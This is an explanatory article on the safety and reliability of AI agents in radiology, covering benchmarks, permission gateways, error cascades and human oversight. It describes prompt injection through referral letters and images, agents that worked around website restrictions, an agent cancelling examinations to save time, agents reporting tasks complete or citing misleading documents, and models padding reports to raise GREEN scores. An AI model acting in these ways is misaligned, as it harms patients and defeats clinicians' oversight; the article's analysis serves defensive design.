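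*Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide to governing agentic systems, warns that an agent working from a copy of the record may act on information that has changed since the last synchronization. For example, a kidney test might come back after the agent has picked a protocol with contrast dye. Rereading the important values just before acting avoids most of this problem. FHIR also lets a server refuse an update to a record that has changed since the agent read it, but this protects only that record and wouldn't reveal a new blood test.

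The most dangerous case may be a record that belongs to another patient. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* describes a test in which agents copied diagnosis codes from visit headers into patients' records, ten visits at a time. The researchers tampered with one visit per batch by swapping in another patient's header, changing one digit of the record number or altering the age. The agents could enter "unknown" if they were unsure. GPT-4.1 did so for 17.4% of the swapped headers but never for the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, although it left out answers in 12.6% of cases.

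Newer models may be better at noticing records from the wrong patient, but a hospital has little reason to rely on them for this, because ordinary software can compare two record numbers and catch a changed digit every time. Scans from other hospitals are harder to check because the same patient has a different number there, so the software should send mismatches to a person instead of discarding them. An access token limited to one patient also helps, but it doesn't protect against another patient's letter that somebody scanned into the right patient's file.

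### Tests of agents that place orders

MedAgentBench (2025), from Stanford, was the first widely used test of agents that act on health records. It has 300 tasks in ten categories, based on the records of about 100 real patients. Half of the categories can involve writing to the records, such as entering a blood pressure reading, a referral or a drug order. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the best original score, 69.67%, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.

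Chen, Postelnik and colleagues later reached 91% with GPT-4.1. They replaced hand-written web requests with structured tools, added a calculator and told the agent to plan before acting. Adding a memory of past mistakes raised the score to 98%. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because the prompt used to write each memory includes the grader's verdict and a question about what the grader checks for. One stored rule settles the ambiguous blood test by treating a missing result as more than a year old, but another hospital might want the opposite.

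A physician also helped write 300 new tasks. In one, the agent confirms that a patient has kidney cancer and, if the last abdominal CT is more than three months old, orders another and refers the patient to interventional radiology. The agent completed 88.67% of the new tasks.

MedAgentBench never carries out the orders an agent places. Its software checks that a request has a valid format and then tells the agent that it worked. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the problems this hides by running 50 tasks five times each with two small open models at two levels of randomness. The agents issued 189 requests for tests and referrals, but none were on the record server afterwards. Some orders went to an address that the real server rejects, yet the agent received a success message.

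Identical inputs also led to different orders. With Llama 3.1 8B at the more random setting, this happened in all 43 tasks where the model ordered anything. In 26 of those tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. These models are much weaker than the ones a hospital would probably buy, so the rates don't apply to those stronger models. But the false success message would mislead a stronger model too.

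*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by giving each task its own working FHIR server and checking what the agent had created there. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built HealthAgentBench.) The 100 tasks come from real consultations between family doctors and specialists and take an average of 27 tool calls. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%.

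As with HealthAgentBench's knee tasks, one mistake fails the whole task. With nearly seven checkpoints per task, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete only about 46% of the tasks if its errors were independent. GPT-5.5's failures were mostly in clinical reasoning (42.5% of failed checkpoints) and documentation (28.1%). Another 19.4% were in carrying out actions, where the most common fault was writing the right order in a note but never placing it. In the lung-screening example, the report would recommend a CT in three months, but nobody would have ordered one, and a reader couldn't tell that from the report.

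The latest models haven't appeared on the *PhysicianBench* leaderboard. In more recent results from HealthAgentBench, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the 75 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. These scores can't be compared with those from the older tests because the mix of tasks is too different, and many HealthAgentBench tasks involve analysing data rather than placing orders.

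### Sorting actions by consequence

A benchmark usually counts a badly worded note and a wrong order as one failure each. For a hospital, it matters more how much harm the action can do and whether anyone can reverse it. A reasonable set of rules for a radiology agent might look like this:

| Action | Permission | What to log | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | This patient only, for the length of the task | Records opened, time, task and user | Not possible; withdraw access and investigate |
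| Write a draft | Drafts folder only, no power to sign | Text, sources, model version, later edits | Restore the previous version; after signing, issue a correction |
| Reorder the worklist | Move a scan up within set limits; a person approves moving one down | Old and new position, reason | Restore the order; lost time stays lost |
| Change a protocol | Propose only; a radiologist approves | Both protocols, allergy and kidney data, approver | Change it back before the scan; not possible afterwards |
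| Book or cancel an examination | Hold a slot; a person confirms, above all for a cancellation | Old and new appointment, who agreed | Keep the old slot free for a set time |
| Message a patient | Fixed reminder texts; a person approves anything about results | Exact text, recipient, delivery time | Send a correction; the patient has still read the first message |

The two scales don't always agree. Reading a record changes nothing about the patient's care, but nobody can make a stranger's record unread. A draft can contain a serious mistake and still be easy to delete until someone signs it. (Whether the radiologist notices the mistake is the subject of "What human review can and cannot catch".)

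Reordering the worklist is risky because moving one scan up delays others. If an agent wrongly promotes five scans that take ten minutes each, an urgent scan behind them waits 50 minutes longer. Restoring the order afterwards doesn't undo the delay, so the department also needs a maximum wait that the agent can't override.

Cancelling an examination requires more caution than booking one, because another patient may take the freed slot within minutes. As an example of unforeseen behaviour, Bluethgen and colleagues describe an agent that cancels examinations to save time. In their design for follow-up bookings, the agent offers the patient several dates, seeks a radiologist's approval of the protocol where needed and runs a rule-based check before it completes the booking.

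### Hidden instructions and leaks of patient data

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of input, so it can treat a sentence in a referral letter, a web page or an image as if it were the user's command. Planting such text on purpose is an attack called prompt injection.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024) describes 297 prompt injection attacks on vision-language models reading medical images. All the models were vulnerable, including to text in the images that a person would not easily notice. These models are more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models would fail. But an attack could now do more damage, because an agent might also send a message or change a booking.

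No single defence against commands planted in documents is sufficient. Developers can mark retrieved text as data and train the model to ignore commands in it, but the model may still follow one. They can filter out suspicious text, but genuine reports contain many instructions, such as advice to repeat a scan or call a surgeon, and a filter for documents may miss faint text in an image. In a stronger design, a model without tools reads the document and passes only fixed fields, such as the date and type of the last scan, to a second model that can act. The second model never receives the document's wording, but planted text could still make the first model return a wrong date.

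An agent can leak patient data without being attacked. RadioRAG sent its questions to OpenAI and its key phrases to a public website, which was harmless because the cases were already published. A real patient might be identifiable from an age, a rare disease and a recent operation. A hospital can strip names and dates before a search, or search a local copy of the guidelines.

Running the model on the hospital's own computers keeps the data from an outside provider, and a Cornell speaker at the RSNA session argued that many hospitals need this. A locally hosted agent can still email the wrong person, and it can also be less accurate. On *PhysicianBench*, the best open model completed 18.7% of tasks, well under half of GPT-5.5's score, although open models have improved since.

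An agent's memory and logs also put patient privacy at risk. An agent that stores past cases to learn from them may include one patient's details in another's report. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that logs must keep the patient data the agent received if its behaviour is to be audited. The logs therefore need the same protection as the health record, with their own access rules and a deletion date.

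### Permissions outside the model

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping. A line in the prompt that forbids cancellations is the weakest kind of restriction because it works only if the model complies. If the agent's access token doesn't include the right to cancel, a cancellation request fails regardless of what the model was trying to do or whether a hidden instruction prompted it.

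Suppose the agent asks to cancel a CT scheduled for Tuesday. A gateway, ordinary software in front of the RIS, checks that the agent's access token allows cancellations, that the appointment belongs to the patient in the current task, and that a named person approved this exact request. If the agent changes the date after the approval, the approval no longer counts. The gateway writes the request and its outcome to a log that the agent can't edit. It also limits the number of changes per hour, so that a fault doesn't affect a whole day's patients before someone notices.

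When the gateway refuses a request, it should return a plain error so that the agent doesn't report a cancellation that never happened. The gateway should also be the agent's only route to the RIS. An agent could otherwise bypass it through a browser where a staff member is logged in, or with a command line and a stored password.

A gateway can't determine whether a permitted action is a good one. For example, it will accept a draft report that puts the nodule in the wrong lung if the draft is correctly formatted, is for the right patient and comes from an authorised agent.

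## How errors pass from step to step, and how reliability is measured

A report can also go wrong gradually. Bluethgen and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who describes a "12 mm part-solid ground-glass nodule", for which the recommended follow-up is another CT in three to six months. A ground-glass nodule is a hazy patch on CT, and a part-solid one also has a dense component, which makes cancer more likely. One agent shortens the description to "12 mm ground-glass nodule", which changes the recommendation to a CT in six to twelve months. A second agent rewrites this as "12 mm pulmonary opacity", a term too broad to support a clear recommendation. The size stays correct, so someone who reads only the last version has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

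### Cascades, lost context, silent failures and early stopping

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, labels an error as cascading only when a later step uses a wrong result from an earlier step, makes no new mistake, and would probably have succeeded with the right result. By that standard, the nodule example is only partly a cascade. The agent that looks up the follow-up for a "ground-glass nodule" and gets six to twelve months is part of the cascade, because the lookup itself is correct. The agent that writes "opacity" makes a new mistake, which correcting the first agent might not prevent.

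Image analysis is especially prone to cascading errors because later measurements depend on earlier geometry. Ye and colleagues point out that if software misaligns two scans, the assessment of a patient's response to treatment can change. A result may also look more precise than the evidence supports. In a case from *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), an agent drew rough boxes on a two-dimensional screen image, converted them to positions in the patient's body and reported lesion diameters in millimetres.

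Lost context is a different kind of error, in which the agent had the right information but later steps failed to use it. Bluethgen and colleagues give the example of a history of cancer that disappears partway through a task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting extra blocks of text harmed a model's count of its steps far more than its work on each step. An agent might likewise read every scan well but lose track of which ones it has compared.

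A tool can also fail without the agent noticing. Bluethgen and colleagues describe an agent that interprets a CT program's failed output as "no nodules", much like the brain MRI agent that took an empty result to mean the tumour had disappeared. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that analyse satellite images, suggests that visible failures are less dangerous than hidden ones. When a tool call visibly failed, the agents looked for more evidence in over 90% of tasks. But when a tool returned a wrong result that looked valid, an agent running on GPT-5 almost always accepted it. Extra checks on the tools' results reduced this substantially.

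Finally, an agent can stop too early. It may write a fluent report without requesting last year's scan, and every tool call in its log will have succeeded.

### Ten steps at 95% each

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to prepare a report and gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now add a check after every step that catches 80% of the errors and gets them corrected. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a correct run becomes

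0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

In theory, a single check at the end does slightly better. If it catches and repairs 80% of the faulty runs, about 92% of runs end correctly. But errors are harder to catch by then. Right after the first rewrite of the nodule description, a program can compare the two versions and find that "part-solid" is missing, whereas a later check that receives only "12 mm pulmonary opacity" can't detect the omission. Bluethgen and colleagues therefore recommend checking each step, for instance by confirming that the text still includes all the nodule's relevant features. But if each check also rejects 5% of correct results, about 39% of runs will include at least one false alarm.

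The calculation assumes that a step's chance of error doesn't depend on what happened before it or on the patient, and that the check is equally likely to catch any error. The true figure could be lower or higher.

The share of runs without errors could be lower because accuracy tends to fall during a long task. If accuracy starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point per step, only 37% of ten-step runs are free of errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this kind of decline even on simple tasks, where models looked up values and kept a running sum. One cause was that a model's own mistakes, once in its context, made further mistakes more likely. This effect doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake, but it makes recovery harder. Asking the models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. The effect disappeared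 when models reasoned before answering, as most leading models now can, so it may matter less now.

Deleting older steps from the context also helped, but only because the task didn't depend on them. In radiology, deleting older steps could remove the patient's cancer history.

The check may also miss the errors that matter most. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) studies systems where an image tool and a reasoning model assess the same medical image, and disagreement between them raises an alarm. On a yes-or-no question, if both are wrong, they must agree, so no alarm is raised. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from a faulty lung outline that the check also relies on. If the check misses all of those errors and catches 80% of the others, it catches only 40% overall, and 74% of runs are correct instead of 90%.

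However, errors often cluster in difficult cases, which leaves more runs free of them. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right on nine scans out of ten but only 59% on the tenth, which is blurred. It still averages 95% per step, but about 81% of runs are flawless, compared with 60% if errors were spread evenly across scans.

An agent may notice and correct an error before it ruins the run. Two agents with the same final success rate can differ in how well they recover, so *ReCAPA* (2026) proposes measuring recovery separately. Its error propagation rate compares the chance of an error some steps after a mistake with the chance when there was no mistake. A second metric measures how quickly the added risk fades.

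### Success at least once and success every time

An agent can succeed on a case in one run and fail in the next, so researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with independent runs:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

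Pass@k is useful when there is a way to identify the successful run, such as automatic tests for code. A hospital that generated eight drafts of a report would still need a radiologist to decide which one was right. For patients, the better measures are the success rate of a single run and the chance that every run succeeds. Each patient normally gets one run, so an agent with a 90% success rate fails one patient in ten. The chance that it handles eight similar patients correctly in a row is 43%.

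These figures also assume that runs are independent. If an agent always succeeds on the same 90% of cases and always fails on the rest, its single-run rate and pass^8 are both 90%. GPT-5.5's results on PhysicianBench fall between these two patterns. Its single-attempt success rate was 46.3%, so if attempts were independent, it would succeed in all three on about 10% of tasks. It actually did so on 28%, which means that it succeeded or failed fairly consistently on many tasks.

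A consistent agent is easier to plan around, but its errors are harder to notice because running it again gives the same wrong answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency: whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, whether they take similar steps, and whether they use similar amounts of time and money. An agent whose steps vary is harder to audit, even if its answers are right. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench*, agents didn't carry out alignment and segmentation consistently when given the same cases repeatedly.

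### RadABench and simulated tools

*How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RadABench, an early radiology test that separates how well agents handle tools from how well they read images. Its main part contains 2,200 invented patient records and simulated tools that return correct results, so an agent that fails must have chosen, connected or used the tools badly.

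In a revised version from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.1% of the easiest tasks and 32.7% of the hardest. When Zheng and colleagues added irrelevant tools, the agent's execution completion rate fell from 86% with 12 to 15 tools available to 43% with 169, although its planned sequence of tools was only slightly further from the reference. The agent still made plausible plans but more often passed wrong intermediate results, or the wrong inputs, to the next tool. When a necessary tool was missing, agents were better at recognising that the task was impossible than at identifying which tool was missing.

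A later addition uses 165 real cases and working programs. The best scores would have to rise by an average of 15.5% to match what the tools' published performance should allow.

### MedCTA

*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents that had to manage the whole loop with real tools. The benchmark has 107 tasks, each with one or two images or scanned documents. About 40% of the material is radiological, and the rest includes microscope slides, photographs of the retina and written reports. Each task gives the agent a goal, such as identifying the type of blood clot on a CT, but doesn't specify which tools to use.

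The agent has five tools, which extract text from an image, describe the whole image, describe a chosen region, return stored web search results, and do calculations. Every task comes with a reference trajectory of two to four tool calls. A language model drafted these trajectories, and annotators and clinicians corrected them.

Eighteen models attempted each task once. GPT-5.4 did best, with an outcome accuracy of 31.54%, and the best open model, Qwen3-8B, scored 27.80%. No model produced a single trajectory that met the strict standard for correctness. Ashraf and colleagues then supplied the correct next tool at each step, leaving the model to write the request and the final answer. They also tested some models without tools:

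| Outcome accuracy | Model chooses tools | Correct next tool supplied | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.54% | 49.50% | 60.74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.32% | 66.40% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.64% | 49.50% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.08% | not reported | 47.65% |

Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is control, meaning following the required format, choosing the right tool and continuing until there is enough evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 35 points when it no longer had to choose tools. Format or tool-interface errors occurred in 64.2% of runs. The first failure was one of these errors in 58.3% of cases and a wrong choice of tool in 41.6%. In 99.2% of runs, the models made fewer tool calls than the reference.

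The models clearly used these tools badly, but the gains may overstate how much tool choice matters. Ashraf and colleagues describe the assisted test as "full teacher forcing", which normally means the model also receives the correct earlier steps. If so, part of the gain came from better evidence. GPT-5.4 also did better without tools than with the right tool supplied, so better tool choice alone wouldn't have made these tools worth using.

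An agent can reach a right answer by a route other than the reference's, so the absence of strictly correct trajectories is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Claude Opus 4.6 never matched the reference's first step but had the second-highest accuracy. The five runs that followed the exact sequence of tools all ended in wrong answers.

A clinician reviewed 144 runs by four models and gave the models' clinical reasoning an average score of 28.5 out of 100. Only 6.9% of the runs received a high score, so automatic grading doesn't explain the poor results.

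### Why ABRA and MedCTA point to different weaknesses

Ashraf and colleagues attribute the failures in MedCTA to control, whereas Maksudov and colleagues attribute the misplaced marks in ABRA to perception. The difference isn't due to the choice of model, since both groups tested GPT-5.4. In ABRA, GPT-5.4's execution score was at least 0.95 at every level of difficulty. In MedCTA, the same model followed the required format in only 35% of steps and scored 13% for the inputs it gave to tools.

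The tests themselves explain most of it:

| | ABRA | MedCTA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Whole CT and MRI studies | One or two flat images or documents |
| Tools offered | Only those for the type of task | All five |
| Tool calls | Typed function calls with fixed fields | A text format that the model must reproduce |
| Detector | Supplies the findings in some tasks | None |
| Main evidence of failure | A wrong result, such as a misplaced mark | A format error, wrong tool or missing step, as well as a wrong answer |

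Typed calls give the model named fields to fill in, which prevents many format errors. Preselecting the tools removes most of the choice that was difficult for agents in MedCTA. In ABRA, the agent must still give the exact position of a small nodule, which is a demanding visual task. The images in MedCTA are often easier to interpret, as GPT-5.4's score without tools suggests, but the agent has to organise the work itself. Each benchmark therefore mainly exposes weaknesses in the part of the job it leaves to the model.

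The categories also overlap. In one MedCTA task, the CT showed a clot in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver. GPT-5.4's first tool call failed because the model had added a comment to the request. The comment described clots in the arteries of the lungs, and the model's final diagnosis was pulmonary embolism. Ashraf and colleagues count the broken request as the first failure, but the model was already wrong about the image when it wrote the request.

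For a hospital, control errors are probably easier to reduce than perception errors. Developers can use typed calls, give each agent only the tools it needs and block a report until certain steps are complete. RadABench suggests that long tasks will still cause trouble. These measures also don't help a model detect a faint nodule, and newer models' failures on whole scans in HealthAgentBench suggest that perception will be harder to fix.

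### Scoring a report with GREEN and RadMatch

A correct trajectory is only useful if the report is right, and comparing two reports is difficult. They can describe the same scan in different words, or differ only in "left" and "right". GREEN, a common scoring method, uses a language model to compare a draft with a radiologist's report. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

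A draft with four matched findings and two significant errors scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the draft repeats the four correct findings and the language model counts them again, the score rises to 8/10, or 0.80, even though the draft contains nothing new.

This became a problem when developers used GREEN to train models. *CheXalign* (2024) describes chest X-ray models trained to prefer reports with higher GREEN scores. Average scores tended to rise with length, and one model's reports became substantially longer. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports that some were up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition. *CheXalign* also tests a version of GREEN that controls for length.

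RadMatch, released in September 2026, compares reports finding by finding:

1. A language model splits both reports into single findings, including normal ones, and grades each as critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. It matches findings that describe the same thing, even if they disagree about it.
3. Fixed rules and a language model grade the differences in ten attributes, such as side, size, appearance and change over time. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care.

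The main score is the number of errors that involve a finding above the routine level. Padding a report with correct findings doesn't improve the score, because they earn no points. In the nodule example, RadMatch should match "part-solid ground-glass nodule" with "ground-glass nodule" and record a major difference in appearance, because the two need different follow-up. It can also count a missing normal finding as an error. If the doctor ordered the scan to rule out a clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error.

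Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists review 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 cases. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, but agreed with the grade for only 75 of the 100 errors that RadMatch had graded as significant. Radiologists also disagree with each other about significance. On a new set of chest and abdominal CT reports, the correlation between two radiologists' counts was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. The correlation between RadMatch's counts and the radiologists' was 0.53 for all errors and 0.45 for significant ones.

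Simply asking the same language model to count the significant errors worked about as well as RadMatch. The main benefit of RadMatch is that a radiologist can trace each error to a pair of findings and correct it.

Corbière and colleagues also compared report-writing models with a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. On CT, 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset had significantly more errors than the template. CT-Chat reported partly collapsed lung in 57% of the CT-RATE scans where the radiologist had reported it, and in 49% of those where the radiologist hadn't. The finding is therefore almost uninformative when it appears in a CT-Chat draft. RadAgent, the chest CT agent, starts every run from such a draft, and the finding goes into the report unless a later tool call removes it. Another CT model, Merlin, reported a previous hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 86% of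 the patients whose reference report described a prostate.

The template misses every disease, so its success doesn't make it safer. Among significant errors, RadMatch's main score gives a missed life-threatening finding the same weight as an invented nodule that leads to an unnecessary scan. Hospitals should therefore review missed and invented findings separately, starting with the critical ones.

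### What the benchmarks leave out

*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents published up to July 2026. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, stored data and small expert reviews. The studies tested safety, the reliability of the process and performance at other institutions less consistently.

Agents are hard to test on rare diseases because a benchmark may contain few cases or none. If a disease appears on one scan in 1,000, an agent that always misses it can still score 99.9% on a representative set of 1,000 scans. Small tests can also fail to reveal rare but serious errors. Even if an agent made no dangerous errors in 107 tasks, its true rate of such errors could be as high as 2.8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

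Tests on a fixed set of images can't show what happens after a hospital buys a new scanner or changes the software that turns raw scanner data into images. Noise and contrast may change, and a segmentation program that worked well may begin to miss small lesions. The agent still receives an outline in the usual format, so the change doesn't appear in its log. The department would have to repeat part of its testing on new scans.

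Most benchmarks also give little information about harm. MedCTA counts mistaking a clot in the portal vein for one in the lungs as one wrong answer, the same as naming the wrong stain on a microscope slide. ABRA and MedCTA also report only one attempt per model and task, so they don't measure how much results vary between runs. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch five times and found that its agreement with radiologists barely changed, but this shows only that the scoring is stable.

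A hospital can fill some of these gaps by testing an agent on its own past cases. Running the agent eight times on each of 50 cases takes 400 runs and shows which cases it gets right every time. Testers can replace one tool result with a wrong but plausible one, such as 5 mm for a 7 mm nodule, and count how many final reports repeat the error. They can also make some tools return nothing and count how often the agent reports something as normal when no tool has checked it.

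## What human review can and cannot catch

Testing an agent on past cases won't remove all of its errors, and nearly every design for a radiology agent relies on a person to catch the rest. How many errors that person catches depends on when they step in, what they can see and how much time they have.

### Three forms of supervision

Hughes (2026), in *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop*, describes three arrangements that can coexist in one department:

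- In the loop, a person approves every action. An agent drafts a CT report and proposes a follow-up date, and neither takes effect until the radiologist accepts it.
- On the loop, a person monitors the system and can intervene. An agent reorders the worklist all day, and a radiologist moves a scan back up if its position looks wrong.
- Off the loop, the system works alone and a person audits samples afterwards. A program clears normal chest X-rays, and a radiologist rereads some of them each month.

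Hughes illustrates the last arrangement with ChestLink, which clears 40–80% of chest X-rays at the sites that use it and involves a radiologist only when its result is uncertain. ChestLink reads one type of image and doesn't choose its own steps, so it isn't an agent.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what a radiologist can do about a doubtful output: ignore or override it, look at part of the image again, change the order of cases, get a second opinion or escalate an urgent finding. The radiologist has to notice a problem before doing any of these, so monitoring works only if problems are visible. If an agent wrongly moves a scan to the bottom of a long worklist, for example, nobody has a reason to open it.

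Audits are better at measuring common errors than at catching rare ones. If a program clears 10,000 X-rays and ten of them show a serious disease, a radiologist who rereads a random 5% has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten.

### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. They treat it as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, and name their five levels after the user's role. Applied to radiology, the levels might look like this:

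| Level | User's role | How the agent works | Radiology task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on command | Measures a nodule when the radiologist asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Adds measurements while the radiologist writes findings in the same draft |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, but asks for advice | Prepares a screening report and asks which earlier scan to use as the baseline |
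| 4 | Approver | Stops only for obstacles and consequential actions | Arranges a follow-up CT and waits for consent before booking it |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone; the user can watch or switch it off | Reorders the worklist overnight |

One agent can work at several levels of autonomy. It might search PACS without asking but wait for consent before it cancels an appointment, so a department should set the level for each action rather than for the whole product.

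Speakers at the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 AI conference also presented a five-level scale, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*. It runs from a system that only observes to one that operates fully on its own. (On Feng and colleagues' scale, by contrast, the user is the observer at the highest level.) The speakers agreed that oversight has to tighten across the top three levels.

BeeHealthy, a Finnish platform that handles scheduling, identification and consent with no person involved at any step, belongs near the top of either scale. UpHill, which has triaged more than 40,000 patients through Portugal's national health line, is harder to place. Nurses review its decisions, but its position depends heavily on whether they do so before or after the patient acts on the advice.

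Hatim Abdulhussein, who heads an NHS innovation network in south-east England, told the conference that "every agent should be paired with a human". His team has added twelve dimensions of risk to the autonomy scale, including an agent's reach and the data it can access. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) probably describes a version of the same scheme. It combines Feng and colleagues' levels with twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity, and one high score is enough to put an agent in the highest risk tier.

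ARC gives regulated data a high score, and patient records would presumably count as regulated. Nearly every radiology agent would therefore be placed in the top tier, whether it only summarises old reports or cancels appointments. A hospital would learn more from the individual scores, especially the one for reversibility, than from the tier.

### Why an agent is harder to review than an answer

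A radiologist can check many false statements against the scan. If a draft places a right-lung nodule in the left lung, the images show the error. Omissions are harder to catch. If the agent in the lung-screening example misses last year's scan, nothing in its draft contradicts the current images. To find the mistake, the radiologist has to suspect that an earlier scan exists and look for it, repeating work the agent was supposed to do.

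The agent has also chosen the measurements and the guideline by the time the draft appears. A reader who accepts those choices can check every sentence and still reach the same wrong conclusion as the agent. The agent's log helps somewhat because it includes any search that returned nothing, but it doesn't show everything that influenced the result. For example, RadAgent acknowledged a user's hint in at most 37% of the cases where its answer changed to match the hint.

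Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people check an agent's steps. Their three studies each had 12 employees of a technology company and an agent that browsed the web. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

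In the next study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants who missed an error often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. A summary showing that a radiology agent searched the archive, measured the nodule and applied Lung-RADS would also seem reasonable, even if the agent's answer was wrong.

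The researchers then built a new display organized around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined the errors that reviewers of radiology agents would have to find. In October 2026 they ran six agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on simulated paperwork. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for a cancer team's meeting, and updated the status of follow-up scans. Most of the 48 scenarios also had a version in which an outside document contained a plausible false statement, such as the wrong side for a collapsed lung in a transfer letter.

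With only ordinary permission checks, the agents made at least one high-severity error in 14.9% of the clean runs and 25.0% of the misleading ones. They opened the misleading document in 83% of the misleading runs, whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in those runs cited it as a source. A reviewer who follows the citation will find that the document supports the statement, so to catch the error the reviewer also needs the document that contradicts it.

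In the simulation, 55% of the serious errors arose when the agent reported that a task was complete, for instance without asking anyone to settle which side was affected. The simulation had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many of these errors a radiologist would catch.

### How radiologists respond to wrong output

Most experiments on human review gave radiologists a single output, such as a mark or score on a mammogram, rather than an agent's work. The clearest estimate, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment with a simulated AI system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers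 rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a real commercial program. For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on points in these images slightly less often when they used the program.

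The program's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms that it had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the program put three marks, scored at 10% to 35% suspicion. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it.

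The readers handled false marks well but did poorly when marks were missing. A draft report that leaves out a lesion might have an effect similar to that of a missing mark, although a report is a different kind of prompt.

Explanations of the AI's advice may help reviewers catch errors, but the evidence conflicts. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* covers a 2026 study led by the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When readers saw the advice first, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. With heatmaps of the regions that had influenced the AI, this fell to 17.8%. Without heatmaps, the least experienced readers were misled more often than the most experienced (41.7% against 30.0%), though each group had only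 two people.

The radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice before the heatmap round, so practice may account for some of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an older randomised experiment in which systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which wasn't a significant difference. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

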